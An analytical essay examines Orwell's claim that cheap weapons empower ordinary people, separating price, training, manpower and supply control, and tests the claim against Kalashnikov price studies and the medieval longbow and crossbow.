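# Price, training, manpower and supply control in theories that link weapons to political power

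## The claim that cheap weapons help the people, and the four variables inside it

Theories that link weapons to political power hold that the tools a society fights with help to decide who governs it. The best-known modern version comes from George Orwell's essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, ten weeks after Hiroshima. Orwell complained that newspapers had covered the bomb's physics but printed very little on how hard it was to make. He thought this difficulty mattered because, as a general rule, an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is "expensive or difficult to make", but when the weapon is "cheap and simple, the common people have a chance". He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes "inherently tyrannical weapons", and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand-grenades "inherently democratic" ones.

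The idea that cheap weapons help the people is much older than the atomic bomb. *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender, 2025), which introduces a data set on the spread of 29 kinds of arms since 1816, lists some of its precursors. Aristotle tied cavalry to oligarchy, infantry to moderate democracy and galleys to radical democracy. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski held that cheap rifles made mass conscription possible, and that conscription pushed governments towards granting political rights. Orwell put the idea into one quotable sentence, so it is hard to see how many separate claims he was making.

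### What Orwell's rule contains

"Expensive" and "difficult to make" are different properties. Orwell joined them with "or" but joined "cheap" and "simple" with "and", so on a strict reading, a weapon that costs little but is hard to manufacture belongs with the tyrannical ones. The breech-loading rifle, which loads from the rear of the barrel, is roughly that kind of weapon, yet Orwell counted it as democratic while conceding that it was "a comparatively complex thing". He gave four reasons, only one of them about price: scores of countries could make it, and it was "cheap, easily smuggled and economical of ammunition".

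Similarly, he credited the musket with making the American and French revolutions possible because it was fairly efficient and so simple that people could produce it almost anywhere. The second reason concerns where weapons come from. A musket that only a royal arsenal could make would have been far less useful to a rebel, even at the same price.

"Simple" is also ambiguous, since a weapon can be simple to make or simple to use. The longbow, which Orwell put on his democratic list, is a shaped length of wood, but it took years to master. Orwell never mentioned how long people need to learn a weapon, or how many people a force needs before the weapon is useful.

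He had "no doubt exceptions can be brought forward", and he added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". This second qualification is important because it makes the value of any weapon depend on what the other side has. The word "dominant" is also an important qualification. Hand-grenades and bombing planes, one on each of his lists, both existed in 1945, but he thought the age was moving towards despotism because bombers, not grenades, decided wars.

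Orwell also failed to separate contests between individuals and the state from contests between poor and industrial countries. His examples for the rifle are Boers, Bulgars, Abyssinians, Moroccans and Tibetans, who "could put up a fight for their independence". Most of these peoples were resisting foreign powers, and Abyssinia was itself an empire. A rifle that helps a small state hold off a large one may not help the small state's own subjects, and may even arm their ruler against them. The American and French revolutions are closer to the cases his rule is supposed to explain.

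### Popular leverage and the four variables

The claim concerns *popular leverage*, the ability of people outside the ruling group to win concessions, either because they can fight or because rulers need their service. Concessions might include a vote, a lighter tax or a legal right. People may win these without revolting if a revolt would badly hurt the rulers, and without making any threat if the rulers cannot do without their service.

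Four properties of a weapon could plausibly produce it, and "cheap" in ordinary speech covers all of them.

*Unit price* is what one weapon costs to buy. It matters most directly to people who must buy their own weapons. It also changes less over time than one might expect. According to Scientia's *Democratisation Becomes Less Likely When Arms Technology Surpasses Economic Development*, a summary of research by Hariri and Wingender, a modern assault rifle costs the American government only 2.5 times as much as a flintlock did in the first half of the nineteenth century, though it is far deadlier.

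*Training requirement* is the time and practice a person needs to use a weapon effectively. If it is low, a crowd can become an armed force in weeks. Buying a weapon with a high training requirement achieves little unless somebody organises and tolerates the practice.

*Manpower requirement* is the number of people a force needs to be effective with a given weapon. It depends on both the weapon and the tactics that suit it. Hariri and Wingender point out in *The Perils of Modern Arms* that muskets took little training but worked best in volleys, so armies had to be large to succeed in battle.

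*Supply control* is the power to grant or withhold production, ammunition, parts, repair or continued access. A government, a manufacturer, a foreign patron or nobody in particular may hold it. Supply control is weak when many workshops can make a weapon and its ammunition, and strong when only one factory makes a spare part that fits, regardless of the weapon's price.

These variables affect one another, and supply control in particular affects price. *Weaponomics*, a study of the world market in assault rifles, compiled a price index for Kalashnikovs across countries and years from field reports and journalists' accounts. It found that measures of how hard it was to trade weapons illegally across a border were consistently significant in explaining price differences. Low prices may therefore partly reflect weak control. Arguments from price alone call for caution, since a fall in price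 may be the effect of something else that caused the political change.

### Being able to fight and being needed

The two routes to leverage give a ruler different reasons to make concessions. With *being able to fight*, the ruler concedes because refusing might bring a revolt that is difficult or impossible to put down. This route depends on whether people can get weapons, learn to use them and keep using them against the ruler's wishes. With *being needed*, the ruler concedes because the army cannot function without the willing service of many people. They have bargaining power even if the state owns every weapon and locks them all up at night.

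Aristotle paired galleys with radical democracy, although a galley was a warship that no poor man could buy or hide. On Orwell's wording, it should be a tyrannical weapon, like the battleship. But each galley needed a large crew of rowers, so a city that depended on galleys also depended on the men who rowed them. Aristotle's pairing therefore follows manpower rather than price.

The same change in weapons can therefore strengthen one route and weaken the other. Suppose an army replaces muskets that are effective only in massed volleys with rifles that let a dozen people do serious damage. A small band of rebels can now achieve more, which strengthens the first route. But the ruler can also hold the country with fewer soldiers, so the ordinary recruit has less bargaining power. We can't tell from the price of the rifle whether people outside the ruling group gain overall.

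Hariri and Wingender think that twentieth-century arms closed both routes at once. In their account, tanks and aircraft made it easier for authoritarian governments to repress revolutions, so people lost the ability to fight. They also argue that these arms made the mass army obsolete, so governments no longer needed the people as soldiers and the link between conscription and representation was cut. Hariri and Wingender quote Orwell's rule to support the claim about repression. The rule fits the claim about conscription much less well, since a government can stop needing soldiers for reasons unrelated to whether its subjects can afford a gun.

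These routes can overlap. A contributor to Age of Revolutions (2026), a history website, argues that militia service put guns into ordinary hands in early modern western Europe. Governments wanted men for defence, the guns spread, and farmers and bandits found their own uses for them. Rising crime then led people to demand the right to carry guns for protection. Orwell had seen a version of this during the Second World War, when Britain, expecting a German invasion, armed a part-time volunteer force called the Home Guard. In his *Evening Standard* article of 8 January 1941, quoted on the website Orwell Today, he called the rifle on the wall of a working-class flat or labourer's cottage "the symbol of democracy". The man had the rifle because the state needed him, but it also gave him some ability to fight.

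### The price of a weapon and the cost of a fighter

Cheap weapons help the people only to some extent, because having weapons does not make them an army. A correspondent in Partisan Review (1941) described a country in which one could hardly walk a few hundred yards in the big towns without meeting "a knot of armed men". These men had weapons and, by this account, excellent morale, but they lacked the means to sustain a long fight. The correspondent saw "great and obvious difficulties" in keeping such a force in the field for more than a week or two at a time, as well as a problem finding officers, and expected that prolonged fighting would gradually merge it into the regular army.

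*Fielding cost* is the full cost of keeping one fighter effective, including training, ammunition, repair and pay. It can be high even when the weapon's unit price is low. Muskets were cheap, but musket armies were very expensive because rulers had to recruit, feed and supply great numbers of men to win. Hariri and Wingender describe how European states built bureaucracies to raise the money and the conscripts, and how rulers granted representation in return. In this account, the people's leverage came less from the low price of each musket than from the total cost of the army, which rulers could not meet without bargaining.

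According to the same paper, modern arms cost far more per unit than muskets and cannon but cause far more destruction "both per dollar spent and per soldier". So a tank is expensive for a citizen to buy, but it is a cheap way for a government to defeat a crowd. Orwell's word "expensive" does not distinguish between these two costs.

Much of the gap between unit price and fielding cost comes from the difference between a *stock* and a *flow*. A stock, such as a rifle, is something a fighter keeps once acquired, while a flow, such as cartridges, must keep arriving. A medieval archer's bow was a stock, though it weakened with use, and his arrows were a flow. The English crown is known to have obtained more than 1.2 million arrows between 1341 and 1359. Orwell's remark that the rifle was "economical of ammunition" is a shrewd point about flow, since a rebel who needs fewer cartridges needs fewer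 deliveries.

The distinction matters for supply control because a seller of rifles loses most of its hold over the buyer on delivery, while a seller of cartridges or spare parts keeps its hold for as long as the fighting lasts. That seller can cut off supplies when the buyer most needs them, so a person may own a weapon outright and still depend on someone else's permission to fight. Skill behaves like a stock, and no government can confiscate it in a raid, but it fades without practice.

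### Five weapons compared

The scores below are rough judgements of each weapon relative to the other four. Supply control is how easily a state or manufacturer can cut users off.

| Weapon | Unit price | Training requirement | Manpower requirement | Supply control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longbow | Low | Very high | High | Weak |
| Crossbow | Moderate | Low | Moderate | Moderate |
| Flintlock musket | Low | Low | High | Weak |
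| Modern assault rifle | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Military helicopter | Very high | Very high | Very low | Strong |

The longbow's scores rest largely on *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* (Allen and Leeson, 2015), which describes the bow as cheap and easy to make but as requiring rulers to train large numbers of citizens, in contrast to the crossbow. Bows recovered from the *Mary Rose*, a Tudor warship, support the point about training. World Archery's *The history of the English longbow* gives their draw weights as 100 to 180 pounds, which would have taken many years of hard practice to master. It also reports that almost all the yew came from the continent, so the "weak" score for supply control fits the craft of bow-making better than it fits the best wood. The crossbow's lock holds the string back, which spares the shooter most of that practice but adds parts that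 a village carpenter could not easily make.

Supply control for the musket is "weak" only with respect to the gun itself, since governments took a close interest in gunpowder. Assault rifles and their cartridges are made in factories, but so many rifles are in circulation that no single supplier can cut everyone off. A helicopter needs only a small crew in the air, but it also needs mechanics, fuel and a steady flow of parts from very few makers.

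The columns group the weapons differently. The longbow and the musket match on everything except training, where they are near opposites. The longbow and the helicopter both demand years of instruction, though few people would class them together politically. The longbow, the musket and the assault rifle are the democratic weapons if the test is price, but the crossbow replaces the longbow if the test is training. If the test is how many people a ruler must recruit, the assault rifle looks closer to the helicopter than to the musket.

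In Orwell's best examples, all four variables point the same way. The musket was cheap, quick to learn and easy to make in many places, and it needed many men, so its association with revolution cannot show which of those properties mattered. Bombing planes were the opposite on all four, so they cannot show it either. Cases where the variables disagree are more informative because they could show which one predicts popular leverage. These cases are no longer only historical. Stanley (2025), in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, applies Orwell's choice between tank and musket to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

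## The view that price decides who can fight

If a group has a budget B and each weapon costs c, it can arm B/c people, so halving the price doubles the number it can arm. This argument concerns whether people are able to fight, not whether they are needed as fighters, and it assumes that people who want weapons must buy them.

In Uganda, a Kalashnikov cost a private buyer about $500 in the late 1980s and $86 in the early 2000s, according to *What Price the Kalashnikov?*, a chapter in the Small Arms Survey's 2007 yearbook. A group with $50,000 could have bought 100 rifles at the earlier price and 581 at the later one.

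The argument is stronger if a revolt needs a minimum number of armed people to survive its first encounter with the police. If that minimum were 300, their rifles would have cost $150,000 at the earlier price and $25,800 at the later one. Many clans, parties and village associations could raise the second sum but not the first. A ruler who once had to worry only about rich or foreign-backed rivals would then have to worry about poor ones too. This is probably the most defensible reading of Orwell's rule.

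### Cheaper, lighter and deadlier weapons

Dividing a group's budget by the price of a weapon shows how many it can buy, but not what each one can do. In *The Virulence of Violence*, an early 2001 article in The Washington Post, the political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that weapons were becoming cheaper, more portable and more lethal. He added that communications were improving, and that it was getting easier to learn where to find weapons and how to use them. He thought these trends together had increased the destructive power of small violent groups around the world.

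He borrowed two terms from epidemiology. The "virulence" of violence is its fatality rate. A band of teenagers with AK-47s can kill or wound hundreds of villagers within minutes. He guessed that the same band with bolt-action rifles might have hit a dozen. "Infectiousness" is the tendency of one attack to cause another, as bereaved families acquire the same weapons and take revenge. If the price of a weapon halves while the harm it can do rises tenfold, the same budget buys twenty times as much harm.

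His main example was the Tamil Tigers, separatists then fighting the Sri Lankan government. The Tigers had rocket-propelled grenade launchers and night-vision glasses before the army did, and they used satellite positioning to aim projectiles. But they also had members overseas and a fleet of deep-sea freighters that kept them supplied with arms and ammunition. Few poor groups could afford this, so the Tigers are better evidence for the power of steady money and good organisation than for the power of cheap rifles.

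Homer-Dixon identified another source of destructive power that also has little to do with price. In *The Rise of Complex Terrorism*, published in Foreign Policy, he argued that a small group can do more damage in rich countries because they depend on intricate networks and concentrate vital assets in a few places. The damage from an attack on an electricity grid, for example, may depend more on the grid's design than on the cost of the explosives.

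### Evidence from the price of a Kalashnikov

In *Weaponomics*, Phillip Killicoat used his index of Kalashnikov prices to test whether cheap weapons make war more likely. He chose the Kalashnikov because it is found almost everywhere and its variants are similar enough to compare. The index has 326 observations from 115 countries and covers prices for non-government buyers between 1986 and 2005, in five-year periods. More than half of the prices came from a Norwegian archive on the black market in small arms. The average price was $471 overall and $156 in Africa, and individual prices ranged from $12 in Angola to $6,000 in Japan.

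Supply explained prices better than demand did. Rifles cost more where governments were effective and less where neighbouring countries spent heavily on their armies, perhaps because weapons leaked across the border or governments passed them to rebels next door. Rifles were also cheaper where there had been civil wars. After allowing for such factors, Killicoat found that a rifle still cost about $200 less in Africa than elsewhere. He attributed this to porous borders, though the variable he used records only whether a country is in Africa. The homicide rate and the share of young men in the population made no detectable difference to prices.

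Killicoat found that weapon prices did not fall after the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Homer-Dixon had partly blamed for the flow of arms into poor countries. Killicoat's explanation was that the superpowers' allies had been reselling their weapons throughout the cold war. However, he had only 45 prices from before the collapse, too few to settle the matter.

He then added rifle prices to a standard statistical model of civil war. Cheaper rifles were associated with a higher risk of war, independently of the other risk factors in the model. The effect was small. A 10 per cent rise in the world price would lower the risk by about 0.5 per cent, roughly the same as a 0.5 per cent rise in income per head. The finding held under several statistical methods for separating the effect of prices on war from the possible effect of war on prices.

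Two problems limit how far these numbers can be trusted. Killicoat's models explain less than a fifth of the variation in price. His table also gives identical prices for India and Bangladesh, and for Cuba and Grenada, in every period for which it has data on them, which suggests that one report sometimes supplied the price for both countries.

Later researchers have tried to get prices closer to those in actual sales. Informants for the Small Arms Survey's *Price Watch* (2013) asked dealers in Lebanon, Pakistan and Somalia for prices every month from February 2011 to September 2012. The name "Kalashnikov" covered rifles that differed widely in price. In Pakistan, in a single month, a second-hand rifle said to be Russian cost about $760, a new one almost $1,900 and a local workshop's copy $140. *Illicit Small Arms Prices* (Marsh and McDougal 2020) introduced two more data sets, one of which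 records individual transactions.

Prices also rise when people expect a war. The price of an AK-47 in Afghanistan tripled during 2012 as people prepared for the departure of NATO-led troops. In Iraq, rifles sold for $50 to $80 after the army's defeat in 2003 and for $400 to $800 by 2006, while the insurgency grew. This is compatible with Killicoat's finding if cheap rifles make a war easier to start and the war then raises their price. But a high price alone is hard to interpret, since supply may be low or demand may be high. In the formula B/c, the price is fixed, which is reasonable for one small buyer but wrong for a whole country arming itself.

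In Somalia, changes in supply control seem to have caused much of the movement in rifle prices. *The Price of Civil War* (Bahadur 2022) reports that the average price in Mogadishu roughly doubled between 2011 and 2015, after the government drove the open arms markets underground. In 2018, looters emptied a training base run by the United Arab Emirates, and the price temporarily fell from $1,350 to $700. Bahadur's own survey of 13 other places in 2020 and 2021 found an average of $1,422, about nine times Killicoat's figure for the country in the early 2000s. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different markets, but rifles clearly became much more expensive, and Somalia's armed groups kept fighting.

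### The state can buy cheap weapons too

A fall in price helps every buyer. Suppose the group with $50,000 faces a government that spends $5 million on rifles. At $500 each, the government can buy 10,000 rifles to the group's 100. At $86 each, it can buy about 58,100 to the group's 581, which is still a hundred times as many. If both sides pay the same price, the ratio of rifles depends only on the ratio of their budgets.

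Defenders of the price view reply that a government that already has a rifle for every soldier gains little from cheaper ones, while an armed group that had almost none gains a lot. This is true of rifles, but the government can spend what it saves on something else, such as more soldiers or better intelligence.

The two sides may also pay different prices. Killicoat cites a price of about $180 each for orders of 1,000 or more Russian-made rifles, well under half the average for private buyers. Governments don't always have this advantage, since the average private price in Africa was even lower, mostly for used weapons.

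In early modern Europe, weapons became cheaper while states grew stronger. *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence* (Hoffman 2011) uses prices from England, France and Germany to show that the makers of artillery, handguns and gunpowder became steadily more productive for centuries before the industrial revolution. Much of the benefit went to rulers. In the 1690s alone, French entrepreneurs such as Maximilien Titon, who bought from small workshops, supplied some 600,000 flintlocks. Hoffman's later book, *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, adds that European rulers raised far more revenue per head than rulers elsewhere and spent it on war, although the figures for China and other states are patchy. Muskets became cheaper for ordinary subjects, but kings also had growing budgets to buy them.

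Magesan and Swee (2023), in *Is Happiness Really a Warm Gun?*, studied what happens when weapons become cheaper for governments. They used records of commercial arms deliveries from the United States to 191 countries between 1970 and 2008. Almost all the buyers were governments. High American inflation makes these arms relatively cheap for foreigners, so they compared frequent and infrequent customers after inflationary years. They found that buying more arms made political repression less likely and civil war more likely to break out, but had no effect on how long existing wars lasted. They suggest that a government that buys arms signals its willingness to use violence, which turns what would have been one-sided repression into a war.

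Their estimate covers only governments that buy more when prices fall, but it still complicates Killicoat's result. Civil war seems to become more likely both when rifles are cheap for private buyers and when arms are cheap for governments, so we can't infer from the outbreak of a war that the people have gained power relative to the state.

### Much of the cost comes after the purchase

The formula B/c also leaves out most of the cost of fielding a fighter. If keeping a fighter costs k a year and the money must last T years, the group can field only B/(c + kT) people. Suppose that k is $365, which covers a dollar a day for food but no pay, medicine or transport. This table shows how many fighters $50,000 would support at the two Ugandan prices.

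| How long the money must last | Rifle at $500 | Rifle at $86 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifles only | 100 | 581 | 481% |
| One year | 57 | 110 | 93% |
| Three years | 31 | 42 | 35% |

The price of the rifle falls by 83 per cent in every row, but this makes much less difference in a long war because the rifle is bought once, while food has to be bought throughout. Counting ammunition would shrink the difference further. At the Mogadishu prices in the Small Arms Survey's monthly data, about 1,200 cartridges cost as much as the rifle. Cheap rifles therefore help most at the start of a revolt, and a group that needs years to force a concession has to find a steady income.

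Many rebels do not pay the market price. According to *From Under Their Noses*, an article on how rebel groups acquire arms, most groups get their weapons and ammunition through theft, ambush and corruption, partly because importing arms takes money and a sponsor. For these groups, c is the risk of raiding a police station or the bribe a quartermaster wants. A government that buys more rifles may lower c by leaving more of them in badly guarded stores.

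Marsh (2018), in *The Availability Puzzle*, points out that some of the most peaceful countries have heavily armed civilians and that conflicts tend to start where arms are comparatively scarce. This suggests that cheap and plentiful guns are not enough to cause wars. One explanation may be that an armed group needs weapons only for its own members, and it can get them from traffickers, donors or the state's own stores even if few other people have any. Many gun owners also have no wish to use their weapons against anyone.

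### Starting a war and winning concessions

None of these studies measures whether anyone won a concession. Killicoat measures whether a civil war starts. Benson and Ramsay (2018), in *Transmission of Civil War Conflict through Trade Networks*, measure deaths. They argue that when one civil war ends, arms sellers lose a customer and offer more weapons at lower prices to the countries still fighting. They estimate that the ending of wars in an average year reduces battle deaths by about 4,242, but that the redirected arms cause 386 more deaths in other wars. Their data cover legal trade between states, so many of the buyers were presumably governments. The additional deaths are not evidence that the rebels got more of what they wanted.

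Homer-Dixon thought the spread of cheap arms hindered political reform. Intellectuals he met in Colombo told him that endless violence had embittered Sri Lankan society, reduced the opportunities for democratic dialogue and delayed changes to the constitution and the courts. He also thought light weapons further weakened already weak governments, until they could hardly provide police or working markets. A group in such a country may have enormous destructive power and still not win a vote, tax cut or legal right, because the government has little left to give.

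Cheap arms may also make bargaining harder by dividing the opposition. Marsh's *Conflict Specific Capital* (2007) links the form an insurgency takes to how available weapons are and who controls their acquisition. It distinguishes insurgencies led by one organised group from warlordism and from disorganised armed bands. A ruler who makes a concession usually wants the fighting to stop in return. A rebel leader who hands out the weapons can promise that with some credibility, but one whose followers bought their own rifles may not be able to.

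These studies could understate the value of cheap weapons. If the threat of a revolt is enough to win a concession, statistics on civil wars record only peace. This kind of leverage matters most to the price view, but it doesn't show up in data on rifle prices and wars.

Price predicts who can begin to arm, mainly among poor groups that must buy their weapons and are close to the minimum number they need. It is a poor guide to whether they can outlast a government with a larger budget, or whether that government will offer them anything. Price also does not determine whether the buyers can use the weapons.

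## The view that training decides, and the case of the longbow

In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability* (1983), the historian Carroll Quigley defined the weapons that favour democracy by ease of use as well as price. These "amateur" weapons are cheap to obtain and easy to use, while "specialist" weapons are expensive and difficult to use. He considered a weapon cheap if an ordinary man could buy it with no more than a year's savings, and easy to use if he could become adept within weeks or months.

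Quigley placed the golden age of amateur weapons around 1880, when the best weapons were probably the Winchester rifle and the Colt revolver. Each cost an American little more than a hundred dollars, and no government could get anything better. He argued that a minority cannot easily impose its rule when most men can get the best weapons. This argument concerns people's ability to fight rather than rulers' need for their service. Around 1100, by contrast, the best weapons were the knight and the castle, which took years of training to use and which fewer than one man in a hundred could afford.

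Quigley's two tests, price and ease of use, produce four kinds of weapon, but he named only two. He had no term for weapons that are cheap but hard to use, or expensive but easy to use. In his chronology of the West, democracy follows amateur weapons after a delay of 50 to 100 years. Price and ease of use always change together in that chronology, a weakness it shares with Orwell's best examples.

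### The longbow and the crossbow

The longbow and the crossbow separate the two, since the longbow was the cheaper weapon and the crossbow was the easier one to learn.

Much of the longbowman's training consisted of building the strength to draw the bow. Rogers (1993), in *The Military Revolutions of the Hundred Years' War*, explains that a bow gets harder to pull with every inch, so the last few inches of the draw store the most energy. He estimates that a six-foot bow drawn to the ear stored about 50 percent more energy than the older, shorter bow drawn to the chest. The archer had to supply all that energy in a single pull. Archers from the wreck of the *Mary Rose* had twisted spines, compressed left forearms and flattened fingers.

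According to the history website Weapons and Warfare, a steel crossbow of the fifteenth century could have a draw weight of 1,000 pounds, and its user wound the string back with a windlass, which made shooting slow. Macmillan's *The Hundred Years’ War, 1337–1453*, a textbook chapter, says that a longbow could shoot five arrows for every one from a crossbow, but that even a townsman could master the crossbow's mechanism.

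The difference in price is less clear than the difference in training. Rogers found that a well-equipped English bowman of the early fifteenth century could buy his bow, arrows, sword, helmet and body armour for £1 6s 8d. A crossbowman could pay as little as 15s 4d for a crossbow, sword, helmet and padded jacket, but his armour was worse, so these totals do not show that a crossbow cost less than a bow. Both men could equip themselves for a tiny fraction of the roughly £32 that a knight's horses and armour had cost in the thirteenth century. A man who saved a halfpenny a day could have bought the crossbowman's kit in about a year.

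By Quigley's tests, the crossbow was arguably an amateur weapon. Some contemporaries saw it as a threat to the social order. William E. Welsh, writing for Warfare History Network, links Pope Innocent II's condemnation of the crossbow in 1139 to the danger it posed to knights and kings, since a peasant could learn it quickly and kill anyone on the battlefield. Commanders ignored the ban. But medieval France used crossbows heavily without becoming noticeably more democratic. Quigley could reply that the knight remained the dominant weapon, in which case a cheap weapon that is easy to use is not enough to make a society more democratic.

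### Why a king might fear the better weapon

Allen and Leeson consider the crossbow inferior to the longbow, and they begin by asking why France and Scotland kept relying on it while English armies won lopsided victories with longbows for almost a century. At Halidon Hill in 1333, for example, an English army of 8,000 men with longbows faced about 15,000 Scots and lost only 14 men, while the Scots lost thousands.

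They argue that a medieval king had to worry about both foreign armies and nobles who wanted his throne. The longbow made him safer from the foreign armies. But he could not wait until a war broke out to train archers, so he needed many of his subjects to practise in peacetime. Those subjects lived all over the kingdom, many near nobles he had reason to distrust. A noble who rebelled could recruit men who already had the skill, and because bows were cheap and easy to make, he could equip them without access to a royal armoury.

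The argument depends on the longbow being both cheap and slow to learn. If it had been quick to learn, a rebellious noble could have trained his own men in a few weeks, whatever the king had decided. If it had been expensive and hard to make, the king could have trained the population and kept the bows locked up. The danger came from training people at public expense to use a weapon that anyone could then get.

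Let G be the value to the king of the longbow's extra protection against foreign armies, p the chance that a noble rebels, and L the extra harm a rebellion would do because the rebel can recruit archers. The king should adopt the longbow if G is greater than p × L. If G is 10 and L is 50, for example, he should adopt it only if the chance of rebellion is below 20 per cent. Allen and Leeson hold that only England was stable enough to meet this condition.

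However, France kept losing battles to archers and had much to gain from better ones of its own, so G was large for French kings too. For the theory to work, they must have feared their own nobles more than another English victory like Crécy in 1346. This is possible, because a usurper would take the throne while an English army might take only a province, but it is a strong assumption.

### How well the theory fits

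Allen and Leeson support their account with historical evidence on political stability, reliance on missile weapons and relative wealth, across countries and over time. Wealth matters because price alone should have pushed a poor kingdom such as Scotland towards the cheaper weapon. On stability, they write that French borders repeatedly expanded and receded between 1100 and 1450, and that independent states took pieces of the territory. Green supports this picture of France in *Resistance and Rebellion against King Charles VII of France (1422-1461)*, arguing that Charles faced persistent opposition and large internal rebellions even as his power grew.

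Still, the comparison involves one kingdom that adopted the longbow and two that did not, so anything else that set England apart would fit the pattern just as well.

There is some direct evidence that a French government worried about trained archers. According to Rogers, Charles VI banned all games in 1384 except those involving the longbow or crossbow. He gave up trying to make everyone train with the bow when he realised that the common archers, if they gathered together, would be "more powerful than the princes and nobles". The story comes from a fifteenth-century chronicler, so it may not report the king's thoughts exactly. In Allen and Leeson's model, the king fears nobles who lead archers, but the chronicler describes a fear of what archers might do to nobles. The 1384 order also encouraged the crossbow, which suggests that the worry was the number of trained commoners, whichever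 weapon they used.

England's supposed stability is the most obvious target for critics. The security writer Bruce Schneier posted the article's abstract on his blog in *Security Trade-offs in the Longbow vs. Crossbow Decision* (2016), and a reader replied with a list of English upheavals that included the revolt against Edward II, the rising of 1381, Henry IV's seizure of the crown and the Wars of the Roses. Another reader, in the Boing Boing forum discussion *Solving the "Longbow Puzzle"*, noted that the rebels at the battle of Shrewsbury had longbows too.

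Allen and Leeson could answer that England only had to be more stable than its neighbours, and that their theory predicts rebels with longbows once a king adopts the weapon. This is a fair reply, but it makes the theory difficult to test, because peace could then be taken as evidence that England was stable enough for longbows and violence as evidence that longbows help rebels. A better test is how stable England was before its kings committed themselves to the longbow. Edward II lost his throne in 1327, only six years before Halidon Hill, which fits the theory poorly.

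France did eventually raise archers from the general population. TIFAM's *One Bowman from Every Parish* (2026) describes an ordinance of 28 April 1448 in which Charles VII demanded a bowman from each parish. Allen and Leeson have a good reply to this example. Musée de l'Armée's *A time of reform and experimentation* explains that Charles had by then obtained a permanent tax and, in 1445, set up a standing army of 15 companies that served only him. With his own army nearby, a rebellion was both less likely (lower p) and less dangerous (lower L). The ordinance also called for far fewer archers than the English system trained.

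Scotland is a harder case to explain. A Bushcraft UK forum thread, also titled *Solving the "Longbow Puzzle"*, points out that Scottish kings banned football in 1424, and football and golf in 1457, so that men would practise archery. A king who feared archers would hardly have tried to create more of them. Perhaps few people obeyed, but in that case Scotland lacked archers because its kings could not get the archers they wanted.

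### Other reasons why England had the archers

Historians have several explanations that do not depend on fear of rebellion. Weapons and Warfare's *What drove the rise of the English longbowman* (2019) emphasises that thirteenth-century England could not raise as many armoured horsemen as France or the German states. Between 1230 and 1285, its kings extended the duty to own arms to free men and serfs alike, until it specifically exempted no healthy layman between 16 and 60 outside the nobility. They wanted these men for peacekeeping as well as war. Because much of this system was in place decades before the longbow's famous victories, no king had to make a single decision about whether to risk having so many archers.

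Rogers attributes England's supply of strong archers to decades of almost constant war against the Scots and Welsh, and notes that the best came from Cheshire, on the Welsh border. Edward I took more than 10,000 archers to Scotland in 1298, or three for every mounted man-at-arms, according to *Catapults are not Atomic Bombs* (2017). France tried many times to produce a comparable body of archers and never succeeded. Because longbowmen took so long to train, a kingdom that needed missile troops within the year had little choice but to use crossbows.

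Allen and Leeson might say that the French attempts failed because kings came to fear the archers and gave up, as Charles VI seems to have done. Rogers's account allows for this, since he reports both the failures and the fear. It is difficult to tell whether a king gave up out of fear or was unable to create archers.

The longbow's advantage may also have been smaller than the puzzle assumes. *Crécy*, a review in the London Review of Books, credits the English victories to a system that combined archers on both flanks, dismounted heavy infantry in the centre and horses in reserve. The system worked whenever the enemy attacked a prepared position. Archers had much less to do against an enemy who stayed behind walls, where a crossbowman could wait with his weapon ready until a target appeared. Weapons and Warfare adds that steel crossbows probably pierced plate armour better than longbows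 did. The French also had more archers than the contrast suggests. Prescott (2011), in *French Noble Archers from the lists of those appearing for royal musters*, cites muster regulations as direct evidence that some French nobles went to war with the bow.

Fear of rebellion seems a plausible reason why France did not persist with mass archery. It is a less convincing reason for England's choice, which owed a lot to a shortage of horsemen and long experience of border warfare.

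### Who gained from the archers' skill

Even if Allen and Leeson are right, their theory does not show that the longbow gave ordinary people political power. The rebels in it are nobles competing for the throne, and the archers follow them, so a successful rebellion would replace one member of the ruling group with another. For the longbow to give ordinary people leverage, archers had to be able to fight for themselves or obtain something in return for their service.

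English commoners sometimes fought for themselves. Hodgkins (2018), in *‘Arrayed as if for War’*, examined revolts between 1381 and 1554 and found that the rebels were often much better equipped and organised than their reputation suggests. This was largely because of the county militia, through which the crown required men to own weapons and prepare for war. The militia of Bridport, a town in Dorset, had no bows in 1319 but many by 1458. Rebels used the militia's mustering grounds, and village constables and bailiffs helped raise the men. Gentlemen joined some revolts and lent them legitimacy, but Hodgkins found that the rebels could be effective without them.

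The results were mixed. Rogers credits the rebels of 1381, many of whom had longbows, with forcing the abolition of the poll tax. But they also carried axes and swords and came in very large numbers, so the longbow does not fully explain this concession. When their leader Wat Tyler was struck down at Smithfield, they began to draw their bows, but the young king persuaded them to put down their arms. In 1549, royal armies defeated the rebels of Norfolk and Devon, although Hodgkins thinks both campaigns were hard-fought.

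The evidence that archers gained leverage because they were needed is more indirect. The first record of the Commons meeting separately in the English Parliament dates from 1341, soon after a series of victories by English archers. A man with an income of 40 shillings a year from land had to own a bow, and the same income later gave him the vote. Rogers thinks the archers' military importance contributed to the rise of the Commons, but he gives at least as much weight to the crown's need for taxes. The voters also mostly chose gentry to represent them.

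If archers were hard to replace, they should have been able to demand good pay. Spencer's figures in *Change and Continuity in English Armies, 1453–1513* (2025) cast doubt on whether they could. Edward IV took 11,451 men to France in 1475, and all but 1,278 of them were archers. They received sixpence a day, which was half the pay of a man-at-arms and the same standard rate as in the Hundred Years War. In the contracts for the expedition of 1492, men who fought with bills, pole weapons adapted from a farm tool, also received sixpence, so archers earned no premium over them for their years of practice. Custom may have kept the rates equal, or England may have trained so many archers that each was easy to replace.

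### Skill keeps people out, but nobody can confiscate it

A high training requirement hinders people who want to revolt soon. They can buy or make bows in a few weeks, but they still need ten years of practice, and regular practice by large numbers of men is difficult to hide. English commoners overcame this barrier because the crown wanted them to practise. If the crown had discouraged practice, cheap bows would have been of little use to them. Quigley was therefore right to make ease of use part of his definition.

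Once people have the skill, the same training requirement protects them. A king who keeps 1,000 crossbows in a castle can disarm his crossbowmen by locking the door. If he takes away 1,000 longbows, the archers can make or buy more. He can stop boys from learning, but this works slowly. If a county's archers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 45, four-fifths of them will still be of fighting age five years after the last boy learns to shoot. They will have lost some of their strength, though, if they have also stopped practising.

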